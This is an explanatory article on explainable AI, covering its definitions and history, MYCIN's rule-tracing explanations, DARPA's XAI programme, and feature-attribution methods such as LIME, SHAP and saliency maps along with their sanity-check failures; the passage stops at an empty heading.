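# Explainable AI as an umbrella term: interpreting neural networks, informing the users of decision aids, and studying how people attribute intentions

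## What the term explainable AI covers

Explainable AI, usually shortened to XAI, is research that aims to make the outputs or behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Researchers agree on little beyond that. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, compares many published definitions, which differ on what is explained and to whom. One defines XAI as a way of designing recommendations so that users learn how far to trust them. Another describes systems that explain their inner workings to end users. A third, written for agents that learn by trial and error, requires only that people correctly understand how good the agent is at a particular task, so a system could meet it without revealing anything about its inner workings.

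Suppose a car brakes by itself on a city street. An engineer investigating why looks for the inputs (camera pixels, radar returns) and internal steps that produced the brake command. The person in the driver's seat needs to know whether the car has detected the cyclist ahead, whether it is about to move off again, and whether to take the wheel. A pedestrian at the kerb sees only a car slowing down and infers what it is trying to do, perhaps let her cross.

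Each of these questions has its own body of research, and people call all of it explainable AI. Interpretability research examines what a neural network computes (a neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that a training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets). Research on decision aids examines what people must know to use automated advice or supervise an automated system. Psychologists and some roboticists study how people infer the goals and beliefs of other agents, including machines. An explanation that answers the engineer's question seldom answers the driver's. For example, the driver can't tell what the car will do next from a picture of the pixels that contributed most to the brake command. The pedestrian can correctly judge that the car is yielding without knowing anything about its software.

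### The basic terms

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. "It braked because a cyclist swerved into the lane" is an example. Miller, a computer scientist who surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation, distinguishes this answer from the two processes behind it. The first is working out the causes and selecting a few of them, and the second is conveying those to someone who doesn't know them.

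People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else they expected. Philosophers call the expected alternative the foil. Miller's running example is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. The number of legs is enough to explain why it labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", whereas a full account of the label would also have to cover eyes, wings and stinger. Similarly, "why did the car brake rather than steer around the cyclist?" and "why did it brake now rather than two seconds ago?" have different answers, although both are about the same event.

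A "why" question can also be about either a cause or a purpose. A pen contains ink because somebody filled it, but also because pens are for writing. Miller traces the distinction to Aristotle and cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett for a modern version in which "why" can mean "how come?" or "what for?". The roundness of planets has only a "how come?" explanation because it serves no purpose, while the roundness of ball bearings also has a "what for?" explanation because their makers wanted them round.

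A **mechanistic explanation** cites the events or conditions that preceded an outcome, such as "the car braked because its camera picked up an object in the lane." It need not mention a network's internals, though researchers who study those internals use the word more narrowly and disagree about how narrowly. A **teleological explanation** cites a purpose or goal, such as "the car braked to avoid hitting the cyclist." A **counterfactual explanation** says how the outcome would have differed had something else been different, such as "if the cyclist had stayed in the cycle lane, the car would have kept its speed." Miller warns against confusing the counterfactual, which changes a cause, with the foil, which is an alternative outcome. All three explanations can be true of the same braking car, but only the teleological one raises the question of whether the goal is the car's or its designers'.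 When people take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, they predict what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals, whether or not it really has them.

**Interpretability** is research into what a trained model has learned and how it produces its outputs, for example a search for the part of the car's network that responds to bicycles. Many authors also use the word for a property of the system, but they disagree about what that property is. Miller adopts a definition of interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and equates it with explainability. IEEE's *Explainable AI*, a topic page from the engineers' professional body, distinguishes the two. It defines explainability as being able to say why a particular output occurred, and interpretability as the stronger property of being able to inspect the mechanism directly.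 A car that accurately reports "braking for cyclist" could be explainable in IEEE's sense even if its network were uninterpretable.

A **black box** is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose workings nobody can readily understand, such as a network that turns camera images into brake commands. Héder, of the Hungarian research institute SZTAKI, thinks the term is a poor one, since anyone with access to a network can read every number in it. He prefers "epistemic opacity", because people can read the numbers without understanding them. Opacity in this sense depends on what a particular person knows, so a system can be opaque to a passenger and fairly clear to the team that built it.

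**Faithfulness** (some papers say fidelity) is how closely an explanation matches what produced the output. If the car braked because of a shadow but its display reads "cyclist ahead", the explanation is unfaithful, even if there is a cyclist. Miller's nearest concept is the contrast between explanation and justification. A justification gives reasons why a decision is good, and need not describe how the system reached it. Explanations can also be faithful over a wider or narrower range. Héder distinguishes global explanations, which cover a whole model (often through a simpler model that imitates it), from local ones, which cover a single output and sufficiently similar inputs. A local explanation of why the car braked at this junction might not hold on a motorway.

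### How the label spread

The idea is about as old as AI. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a claim that it goes back to 1958, when John McCarthy described AI systems whose workings people could understand and whose behaviour they could adapt. Expert systems, which came later, reasoned with rules elicited from specialists. One of them, MYCIN, advised doctors on infections and could answer questions about its own reasoning. The word "explainable" was in use by 1985, when Neches, Swartout and Moore published *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, was already funding such work. Paris's *Explainable Expert Systems*, the final report of a University of Southern California project, names the agency as sponsor.

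The phrase "Explainable AI", abbreviated XAI, is usually said to have first appeared in 2004, in van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso's *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*. The paper presented software for Full Spectrum Command, a computer game the US Army used to train infantry captains. The player commanded about 120 simulated soldiers but gave orders only to platoons. The software split an order to clear a building into securing the perimeter and assaulting the building, divided the assault by floor and then by room, and assigned each piece to a smaller group. A separate layer of code made individual soldiers take cover or return fire. As a result, players could have trouble seeing how a soldier's movements related to the original order. Van Lent and colleagues worried that trainees would conclude that their orders made no difference, or would blame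 the software for their own mistakes. So in the review after a mission, the player could click on any soldier under the software's control and choose from a menu of questions about what the soldier's platoon was doing.

The system that gave XAI its name explained behaviour by tracing it to orders and tasks that programmers had written out, along with their starting conditions and goals. This is closer to current work on agents and robots than to the study of neural networks. The label then stayed fairly obscure. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) dates its popularity to DARPA's XAI programme. By then, machine learning had largely replaced hand-written rules, and nobody had written out the rules of most systems that needed explaining.

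### The DARPA programme, 2017 to 2021

DARPA began planning its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, presented the plan to prospective bidders. It covered explainable models, an interface to deliver the explanations, and the psychology of explanation. Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* quotes the programme's goal as "to enable end users to better understand, trust, and effectively manage artificially intelligent systems." The intended end users included an intelligence analyst whose software flags activity for investigation, and an operator who sends out an autonomous vehicle and must decide how to use it next time.

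The work was divided into three technical areas. Eleven teams built explainable models and interfaces, one team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory led the evaluation, which originally used two kinds of test problem, data analysis and autonomous systems. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the programme's second manager, lists the strategies open to the model builders. They could train models with a structure that people can follow, modify deep learning to produce explanations as well as predictions, or experiment on an opaque model from outside, without changing it, to build an understandable approximation. The work rested on the assumption that more accurate models are harder to explain, with deep learning the most accurate and hardest to explain, and decision trees the least accurate and easiest to explain.

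Turek reports a result that somewhat weakens that assumption. A technique from the University of California, Berkeley, uses explanation methods to check an image classifier's first guess by comparing the evidence behind the guess with evidence from the classifier's training. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on bird species, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dog breeds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These modest gains show that explanation methods can improve an opaque model, but not that a transparent model can match one.

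In a retrospective published in 2021, the programme's managers and lead evaluator counted the user studies among its main achievements and acknowledged that two plans had not been carried out. The psychology team was supposed to turn theories of explanation into a computational model and validate it against the other teams' results, but could only produce descriptive models, which helped with the design of experiments. The team's literature review, Hoffman, Clancey and colleagues' *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), asks what makes a good explanation and looks for answers in earlier work on expert systems and tutoring programs. The managers had also meant to test every method on common problems. They decided that variety was more valuable, let teams choose their own domains, and had the evaluators score how well each team had designed its study. I think this was a real drawback, since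 it leaves little basis for ranking one method above another.

The studies involved about 12,700 participants, some 10,800 of whom took part unsupervised, for example on crowdwork sites. Turek concludes that users prefer systems that explain their decisions, that explanations improve performance only when the task is hard enough for help to matter, that they help more when the system is wrong, and that the effort of interpreting them can make people perform worse. Users' preference for explanations is therefore weak evidence that explanations improve performance. In one study, radiologists saw a chest image alongside training examples chosen to teach them why the algorithm had or had not diagnosed a collapsed lung. They became better at predicting the algorithm's diagnosis than at predicting the condition. That is a success for someone auditing the algorithm, but a patient would care more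 about whether the radiologist can identify a collapsed lung.

The managers concluded that no universal solution exists, because a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), one of the funded teams, similarly concluded that explanations need to be closely tailored to their scenario.

### Where to draw the boundary

Miller treats explainable AI (XAI) as a problem of human-agent interaction, at the intersection of AI, social science and interface design. He uses the term loosely for an agent that reveals the causes of its own or another agent's decisions. He complains that most researchers rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and that the experts who build a model are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user. The social sciences suggest that people want one or two causes rather than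 all of them and find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and that a good explainer considers what the listener already believes.

This boundary fits the driver and the pedestrian well but the engineer less well, because Miller concentrates on "everyday" explanations of particular events, while much interpretability research studies what a network has learned in general. A more serious difficulty is that, as Miller observes, if an explanation is meant to win trust, a less likely but more convincing one might sometimes serve better than the true cause. A designer who acted on this would give up faithfulness, and a user who wanted to understand the decision would have no way of knowing.

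Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, divide the field by the kind of system instead. Data-driven XAI explains the decision that a machine-learning black box makes from given input data, such as refusing a loan. Goal-driven XAI aims at robots and agents that can justify their behaviour to a lay user, which helps the user form a theory of mind of the agent (theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others). Their examples sound like ordinary talk about people: the boy opened the window because he believed someone was outside, or because he wanted to see who was there. Such explanations are easy to give faithfully for agents that programmers build with explicit beliefs and goals, because the software logs these as it runs and an explanation can select the relevant entries. A network trained to drive may hold no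 such entries, so a claim about what the car "wanted" would need other support.

A self-driving car fits both sides of the division between data-driven and goal-driven systems, since it learns from data and also pursues a destination. Research on decision aids also falls on both sides. A loan officer's scoring program is data-driven, while Sado and colleagues class a display that keeps a robot's operator informed as goal-driven. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Longo, Goebel and colleagues identify at least two threads in the field, which sometimes complement each other and sometimes conflict. One is practical tools for making learned prediction models more transparent. The division into interpretability, decision aids and the attribution of intentions is thus one of several in use. It sorts research by the question someone is asking, so research on the same car can appear under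 all three headings.

Others sort explainable AI by stakeholder. On Turek's list, developers want fine detail to modify the system, end users want help with a decision and grounds for defending it afterwards, and regulators want to see that patterns of decisions are defensible and meet the rules. The list omits bystanders, such as pedestrians. They are included in IEEE P7001, a draft standard on transparency that Héder describes, which divides people into users, bystanders and experts, and counts auditors, accident investigators and expert advisers in litigation among the experts. Héder thinks the mathematical methods of XAI are for the experts, and that a layperson may be well served by a line such as "other users who listened to this also liked the following". That line gives almost no information about the computation, so whether it counts as explainable AI depends on whose list one uses.

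The vocabulary overlaps just as badly. Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, reviewed 32 papers on robots and other embodied agents and found "transparency" in more of the titles than "explainability", followed by "expressivity", "understandability" and "predictability". Some authors use "transparency" to mean that a robot reveals hidden information about itself. Others use it for a quality of the interface, judged by whether the operator can perceive what is happening, comprehend it and project what comes next. Héder uses it for a feature of the system that makes human understanding possible. "Legibility" usually describes actions that show their own purpose, such as a car slowing early enough for a pedestrian to see that it is yielding. The review's keywords also include "intelligibility", which is close in meaning to "interpretability".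 Wallkötter and colleagues nonetheless found that the definitions all concern an agent's capability to convey its internal workings (its intentions, policy or plans) to a human.

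## How MYCIN explained its medical advice

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing a severe infection and which antibiotics to give. A group at Stanford University built it in the 1970s, when a program's internal workings were fairly easy to convey because people had written them out rule by rule. MYCIN eventually had about 450 rules and about 1,000 more facts in tables, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the team's book on the project. The evidence in the first day or two of a severe infection seldom identifies the organism responsible, so MYCIN didn't have to name just one and instead looked for drugs that would cover the most likely and most dangerous of the 120 organisms on its list.

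### Reasoning backwards through rules

Each rule had an "if" part, a "then" part and a number called a certainty factor. One rule, in plain English, was: if the organism is gram-negative (it doesn't hold a particular laboratory stain) and spherical, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The certainty factor measured how much more strongly an expert would believe the conclusion after learning that the "if" part was true. The experts didn't deal purely in probabilities, but if they had, a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 would have counted as 0.8, because it closes four-fifths of the gap to certainty.

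MYCIN used backward chaining, which means it worked backwards from a goal. If the goal was to identify an organism, MYCIN looked up the rules whose conclusions concerned an organism's identity and tried them in turn. When a rule depended on missing information, finding that information became a new goal, with its own list of rules. If no rule could supply it, MYCIN prompted the doctor for it. MYCIN stopped evaluating a rule as soon as one of its conditions failed to get more than 0.2 of support. This spared the doctor some unnecessary questions, but a consultation still usually involved 50 or 60.

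### What WHY and HOW did

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print part of a consultation in which MYCIN is trying to identify an organism and has already asked 14 questions. Two rules matter at this point, slightly simplified here:

- Rule 003: if the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism has the same oxygen requirements as some members of its category, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.9) that it is one of those members.
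- Rule 037: if the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen), and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that its category is Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

MYCIN tries Rule 003, which needs the organism's category, so it turns to Rule 037 to determine it. It has already established the first three conditions of Rule 037. No rule can supply the fourth, so MYCIN asks in question 15 whether the patient caught the infection in hospital.

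The doctor can now type WHY. MYCIN first states how it has interpreted the question ("Why is it important to know this?"), since "why" alone could mean several things. It then prints Rule 037, separating the three conditions it has established from the one still open, and adds that the answer will help determine the organism's category. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up a level and prints Rule 003, which uses the category to help find the organism's identity. The doctor can keep asking until MYCIN reaches the topmost goal.

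HOW moves down the chain of reasoning instead. When the doctor asks HOW about one of the established conditions, that the organism is facultative, MYCIN replies that Rule 027 gave 0.8 for "facultative" and 0.2 for "anaerobic". When the doctor asks HOW about the gram stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor had answered.

WHY answers are therefore teleological explanations, and HOW answers are mechanistic ones. MYCIN took both kinds of answer from a record called the history tree, which listed every goal, the rules MYCIN had tried for that goal, and the condition that made each failed rule fail.

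After the consultation, the doctor could also type questions in English, such as why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus (the foil). The history tree held no entry for rules MYCIN had never tried, so MYCIN searched its rules for any that could have led to the conclusion "streptococcus". It found only Rule 033, and reported that this rule requires a spherical organism, whereas the patient's was a rod.

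These commands grew out of a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe, who was developing MYCIN, added a command called RULE that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. His colleagues realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify MYCIN's question to a doctor, and by 1973 RULE printed English. That year Gorry, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that a medical program must be able to list the steps and facts behind a deduction so that an expert can correct them. Randall Davis then took up RULE at the start of his thesis work on TEIRESIAS, a program that let medical experts find and repair faulty rules themselves. He renamed the command WHY, built the history tree so that doctors could ask WHY repeatedly, and added HOW.

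### Why the trace matched the computation

MYCIN's explanations were largely faithful because the program generated them from the same rules it used to reach its conclusions. Rule authors composed every rule from a library of 60 basic elements, each with a template for turning it into English. For example, a condition stored as `SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS` came out as "the morphology of the organism is coccus". If someone edited a rule, its English version changed too, whereas a handwritten explanation could have stayed the same and no longer matched the rule without anyone noticing.

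This guarantee covered the rules but not the software that chose and ran them. Scott and colleagues wrote their own understanding of that software into separate routines, one for each type of question, instead of generating explanations from its code. A programmer who changed how MYCIN selected rules but forgot to update the routines could therefore have made some answers false. The choice of drugs was also harder to explain than the diagnosis, because it relied on specialised procedures. William Clancey, then a doctoral student on the project, worked on rewriting that part as rules so that the explanation routines could cover it.

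MYCIN's certainty factors, as in "strongly suggestive evidence (0.8)," reflected both the strength of the evidence and how dangerous it would be to leave an organism untreated. The team eventually concluded, in *Major Lessons from This Work*, that the numbers were better understood as measures of how important it was to act on a conclusion. A doctor who read 0.8 as the strength of the evidence alone would have misunderstood it, even though the display was accurate.

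### Tracing a conclusion and justifying it

Clancey found a bigger gap in MYCIN's explanations when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. MYCIN could show that it had applied this rule, but not why the rule made sense. The rule exists because the drug binds in growing bones and discolours the permanent teeth, and people don't want black teeth. MYCIN contained none of these steps. It didn't need them to give the right advice, since they are the same for every young child and an expert can go straight from the child's age to the decision.

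The missing steps matter when a case is unusual. If a six-year-old had a life-threatening infection that only tetracycline would cure, a doctor who had seen only the rule would not know that it exists to prevent stained teeth, and so could not weigh that harm against the child's life.

A displayed rule could also suggest a medical reason where there was none. Some of MYCIN's rules began "if the patient is over 17 and is an alcoholic". A student might conclude that alcoholism affects infections differently in adults, but the people who wrote the rule included the age condition because they assumed that children aren't alcoholics and wanted to spare doctors an unnecessary question. The order of MYCIN's questions could be just as misleading. It partly depended on the order in which someone had typed in the rules, so sometimes one question came before another only because its rule had a lower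 number. Davis had already pointed out in 1976 that MYCIN lacked both the justifications for its rules and the planning knowledge behind them.

Clancey thought that writing the missing steps into the rules would often make MYCIN worse at diagnosis, because a doctor can't confirm every step at the bedside. For instance, doctors often use the diagnosis to infer how a bacterium entered the body, rather than the reverse. It is also unclear how much detail to include, since a full account of tetracycline soon gets into the theory of chemical bonds. The experts themselves often couldn't say why a rule was correct, or came up with reasons slowly and tentatively. People can also accept a justification that is wrong. Medical students had long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have since discredited that explanation,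 though it still helps students remember the rule.

In the mid-1970s Clancey labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He later decided that "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate.

Each rule in MYCIN could carry a note giving its author's reasons and references to the literature. The program could print the note but not reason with it, so it would have withheld tetracycline from a child even if the note had been wrong or missing. In Miller's terms, the note was a justification rather than an explanation.

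Clancey took a more systematic approach to explaining 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis. He wrote a program that tied each rule to a stage in the usual course of an infection, in which bacteria enter the body, travel to a site, multiply and cause symptoms. For a rule linking alcoholism to the bacterium *Diplococcus*, the program printed that alcoholics can breathe secretions from the mouth and throat into their lungs, and that their defences against infection are weak. The reader still had to know that the bacteria then travel in the blood from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

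MYCIN's diagnostic strategy was implicit in the order of its rules and conditions. Clancey's next system, NEOMYCIN, represented the strategy separately from the medical facts, as general rules about how to proceed that mentioned no particular disease. This made it possible to explain why the program pursued one line of questioning before another. But translating a general rule into English no longer produced a useful answer, because a doctor also needed to know how the rule applied to the patient, so Clancey and Diane Warner Hasling had to build a new explanation facility.

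William Swartout's XPLAIN (1983), at MIT, dealt with the missing medical reasons more directly. Swartout worked on a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. He supplied a model of the relevant causes and a set of general treatment principles instead of attaching reasons to finished rules. XPLAIN generated the advice program from the model and principles, recording each step. If a doctor asked why the program requested the patient's calcium level, XPLAIN could use the record to reply that high calcium adds to the drug's dangerous effect on heart rhythm.

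XPLAIN's approach has an advantage over a printed note, because the medical reason helped to produce the advice program and the record shows how. However, somebody has to know the causes well enough to write them down. The approach would probably have been harder to apply to infections because, as Clancey observed, most of MYCIN's causal rules described complications that are difficult to express as processes in the body.

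### What physicians asked for and what they used

MYCIN's developers assumed early on that doctors wouldn't take advice from a program they couldn't question, particularly since doctors remain legally responsible for what they prescribe. Teach and Shortliffe tested this assumption in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), a survey in which 146 physicians rated 15 possible requirements for an advice program from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The physicians rated the ability to explain its decisions highest, at 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis second to last, at −0.45.

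This is good evidence that these physicians wanted explanations, but they may not have been typical. Of the 146, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61, who were Stanford faculty or local doctors affiliated with the university, were the 41% who returned the questionnaire. However, Teach and Shortliffe found that groups of physicians who disagreed about how computers would affect medicine had much the same requirements. The survey didn't measure whether explanations led to better decisions, but researchers have since studied this in experiments.

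MYCIN was never used on hospital wards, although its advice was good enough. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* reports that eight outside experts made 800 assessments of treatment recommendations and disagreed with MYCIN no more often than with Stanford's own specialists. But the team never ran its planned hospital trial, and it stopped work on the infection rules in 1978.

*Major Lessons from This Work* gives mostly practical reasons. Doctors had to type answers to dozens of questions, including test results that were already on other computers in the same building. They couldn't enter an important fact until MYCIN prompted them for it. The computers were expensive, and MYCIN covered only a narrow range of infections. Most clinicians would rather have phoned a specialist. The team also admitted that the explanations weren't clear enough for a doctor to see quickly why MYCIN had reached a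 conclusion.

MYCIN's builders were the people who relied on its explanations. Clancey (2019) recalls that they used the explanation system every day to refine the program's models of disease and diagnosis. That makes MYCIN a better precedent for explanations that help people maintain a system than for explanations that help a doctor choose a drug.

### When the computation no longer came in words

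Clancey, who later joined the psychology team in DARPA's explainable AI programme, thought that some everyday software had gone backwards since the 1970s. He complained that after his phone's map program recommended a change of route, he couldn't ask how much time it had saved. Adding a command for such questions would not be enough to explain a neural network.

An engineer can record every number a network computes to produce an output, and that record is as faithful as MYCIN's history tree. But people had named everything in MYCIN's record before the program ran, including the gram stain, the organism's category and where the patient caught the infection. Training adjusts a network's numbers without naming the quantities it computes. If a network trained on hospital records suggested *E. coli*, the equivalent of WHY or HOW would return thousands of unlabelled numbers, with no template to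 turn them into English. The tetracycline problem also remains, because a network could learn from past prescriptions to withhold the drug from young children without any record of the reason.

Explaining such a network means either working out what its numbers stand for or describing its behaviour from outside. Either way, the explanation is separate from the computation, so someone has to test whether the two match.

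## Heat maps of what a classifier used, and a test some of them failed

One way to explain such a network is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to one output. The parts might be income and debt in a loan application, or pixels or patches in a photograph. For a photograph, software usually draws the scores as a saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture. A saliency map for the braking car might highlight the cyclist or a shadow on the road.

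Nobody knows the right score for each pixel in advance. A network gives one prediction for a picture with thousands of pixels, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many sets of scores would add up to that prediction. Researchers therefore have to define "contributed", and they have chosen different definitions.

### Gradients

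The gradient measures how much the output would change if one input changed by a tiny amount and everything else stayed the same. If a model computed a loan score as 2 × income − 3 × debt, the gradients would be 2 for income and −3 for debt. A neural network that classifies images behaves roughly like such a formula for tiny changes to any one image, but the multipliers differ from image to image. Software can find the multiplier for every pixel in a single pass backwards through the network, from the output to the image.

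A gradient can miss an input that mattered. Suppose an applicant's income is so high that the score has levelled off near its maximum. A slightly higher income would change almost nothing, so the gradient is close to zero, even though income is the reason for the high score. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a blank baseline, such as a black image, changing it into the real input in small steps, and adding up the gradients along the way. The scores it assigns to the inputs sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the real input and the baseline.

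### LIME's simple local model

Computing a gradient requires access to the network itself. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method that needs only inputs and outputs. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a much simpler model to the black box's behaviour around one input. For an image, it works like this:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
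2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to the class in question, say "wolf".
4. Fit a linear model that estimates this probability from which patches are visible, using only a few patches (ten in the paper's image examples) and giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

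The fit minimises the sum, over all copies, of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))². Here f(z) is the classifier's output for a copy, g(z′) is the linear model's estimate from the list of visible patches, and π(z) is the copy's similarity to the original. The linear model's weights are the explanation. For text, the method uses words instead of patches.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of the posts containing it were about atheism. On a new set of websites about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%.

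They also deliberately trained a flawed classifier, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's maps for the same pictures, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. There was no comparison group, so some of that change may have come from looking at the pictures a second time. Few real classifiers have a flaw this crude.

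The team tested faithfulness directly by explaining classifiers that used at most ten words from each book or DVD review, so they knew which words the explanations should identify. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to simple text classifiers, but nobody has an equivalent list of the features a large image network uses.

LIME also has limits that its inventors acknowledged. No selection of patches can explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the tint is in every patch. If the classifier's behaviour is very irregular even close to the original input, no linear model will match it. Because LIME makes its copies at random, a second run can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

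### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. In feature attribution, the players are the inputs, and the payout is the difference between the model's prediction for a given case and its average prediction.

In an invented example, a model gives an applicant a loan score of 0.20 with neither income nor debt as input, 0.50 with only income, 0.30 with only debt, and 0.80 with both. Income's contribution to the score depends on whether it is added before or after debt, so its Shapley value is its average contribution over both orders.

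| Order | Added by income | Added by debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Debt, then income | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The two values sum to 0.60, the rise from 0.20 to 0.80. Removing income from the model's inputs would lower the applicant's score by 0.50, more than the 0.40 attributed to income, because income raises the score more when the model also uses her debt.

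Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this idea. They proved that, among methods whose scores add up, only one satisfies all three of a set of desirable properties. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists these as local accuracy (the scores sum to the prediction), missingness (an absent input gets zero) and consistency (if a model changes so that an input contributes more, that input's score doesn't fall).

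The proof shows how to share out the credit once the score for every combination of inputs is available, but getting those scores is harder. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so SHAP usually estimates the Shapley values. One version, Kernel SHAP, does this by fitting a local linear model, much as LIME does. Most models also can't run with an input missing. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) describes a brute-force solution, which is to retrain the model on every subset of inputs. Filling the gap with values from other people's applications takes less computation, but the model may then score an unrealistic applicant, such as one with a student's income and a surgeon's mortgage. Two programs that fill the gap differently can give different Shapley values for the same decision.

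### The randomisation tests of 2018

By 2018 researchers had many saliency methods and often judged them by how convincing their heat maps looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that don't depend on appearance. One erases what a network has learned, and the other trains the network on wrong answers. If a map describes what the network learned, it should change in both cases.

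The first test used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers replaced its weights (the numbers that training sets) with random ones, starting at the layer next to the output and working back towards the input in 17 steps until every layer was random. At each step they made new maps of the same images. They also randomised single layers and left the rest as trained. They repeated the test on two smaller kinds of network, one convolutional (it slides small filters across the image) and one not, trained on handwritten digits from MNIST and on small pictures of clothing.

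They compared the maps before and after with four measures. Two were rank correlations, which measure how similarly two maps rank the pixels by importance. One used the signed scores and the other used their absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps with random noise, and the average on each measure was within 0.002 of zero.

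| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures the output's sensitivity to each pixel | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Combines the last convolutional layer's coarse maps, weighted by their effect on the class score | Map changed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value | Signs scrambled, but the object stayed visible |
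| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one | Signs scrambled, but the object stayed visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network | Almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation | Almost no change |

The results for integrated gradients and gradient × input depended on whether the rank correlation took account of signs. The correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised if signs were kept, but stayed high if they were dropped. The bird in the photograph also remained visible in the maps after several rounds of randomisation.

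For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7. They trained the smaller networks to reproduce more than 95% of these labels, which required memorising them. On new images the networks did no better than guessing. Gradient maps changed substantially, as did those from SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image. Grad-CAM's maps became more broken up. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer, and the maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input kept the digit's shape. An analyst could have mistaken any of these last three maps for one from a working classifier.

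In the most worrying example, the network estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Adebayo and colleagues used guided backpropagation to make one map from the trained network and another from a copy whose weights were all random, and the two maps were virtually indistinguishable.

### Why a surviving map cannot describe what the model learned

Software computes a saliency map from the image, the network's architecture (how its layers connect) and its weights. Training changes only the weights, so everything the network has learned is in them. If the map stays the same when random numbers replace the weights, it depends only on the image and the architecture. A radiologist could not tell from the bone-age map whether the network could estimate age at all, let alone which bones it relied on.

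Such a map can still look sensible because it tends to outline whatever is in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that involves no trained model. They explained the resemblance using a very small convolutional network, in which the gradient at each pixel depends on which filters are active around it. The same filters are active throughout an even area such as a clear sky, but the pattern changes at an edge, so edges stand out even when the filters are random. Methods that multiply by the input can also reproduce the picture, because a black background has the value zero. It stays black whatever the network has learned, and a white digit on it stays visible.

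A map that doesn't change can't describe what the model learned, but one that does might still describe it badly.

### The critics

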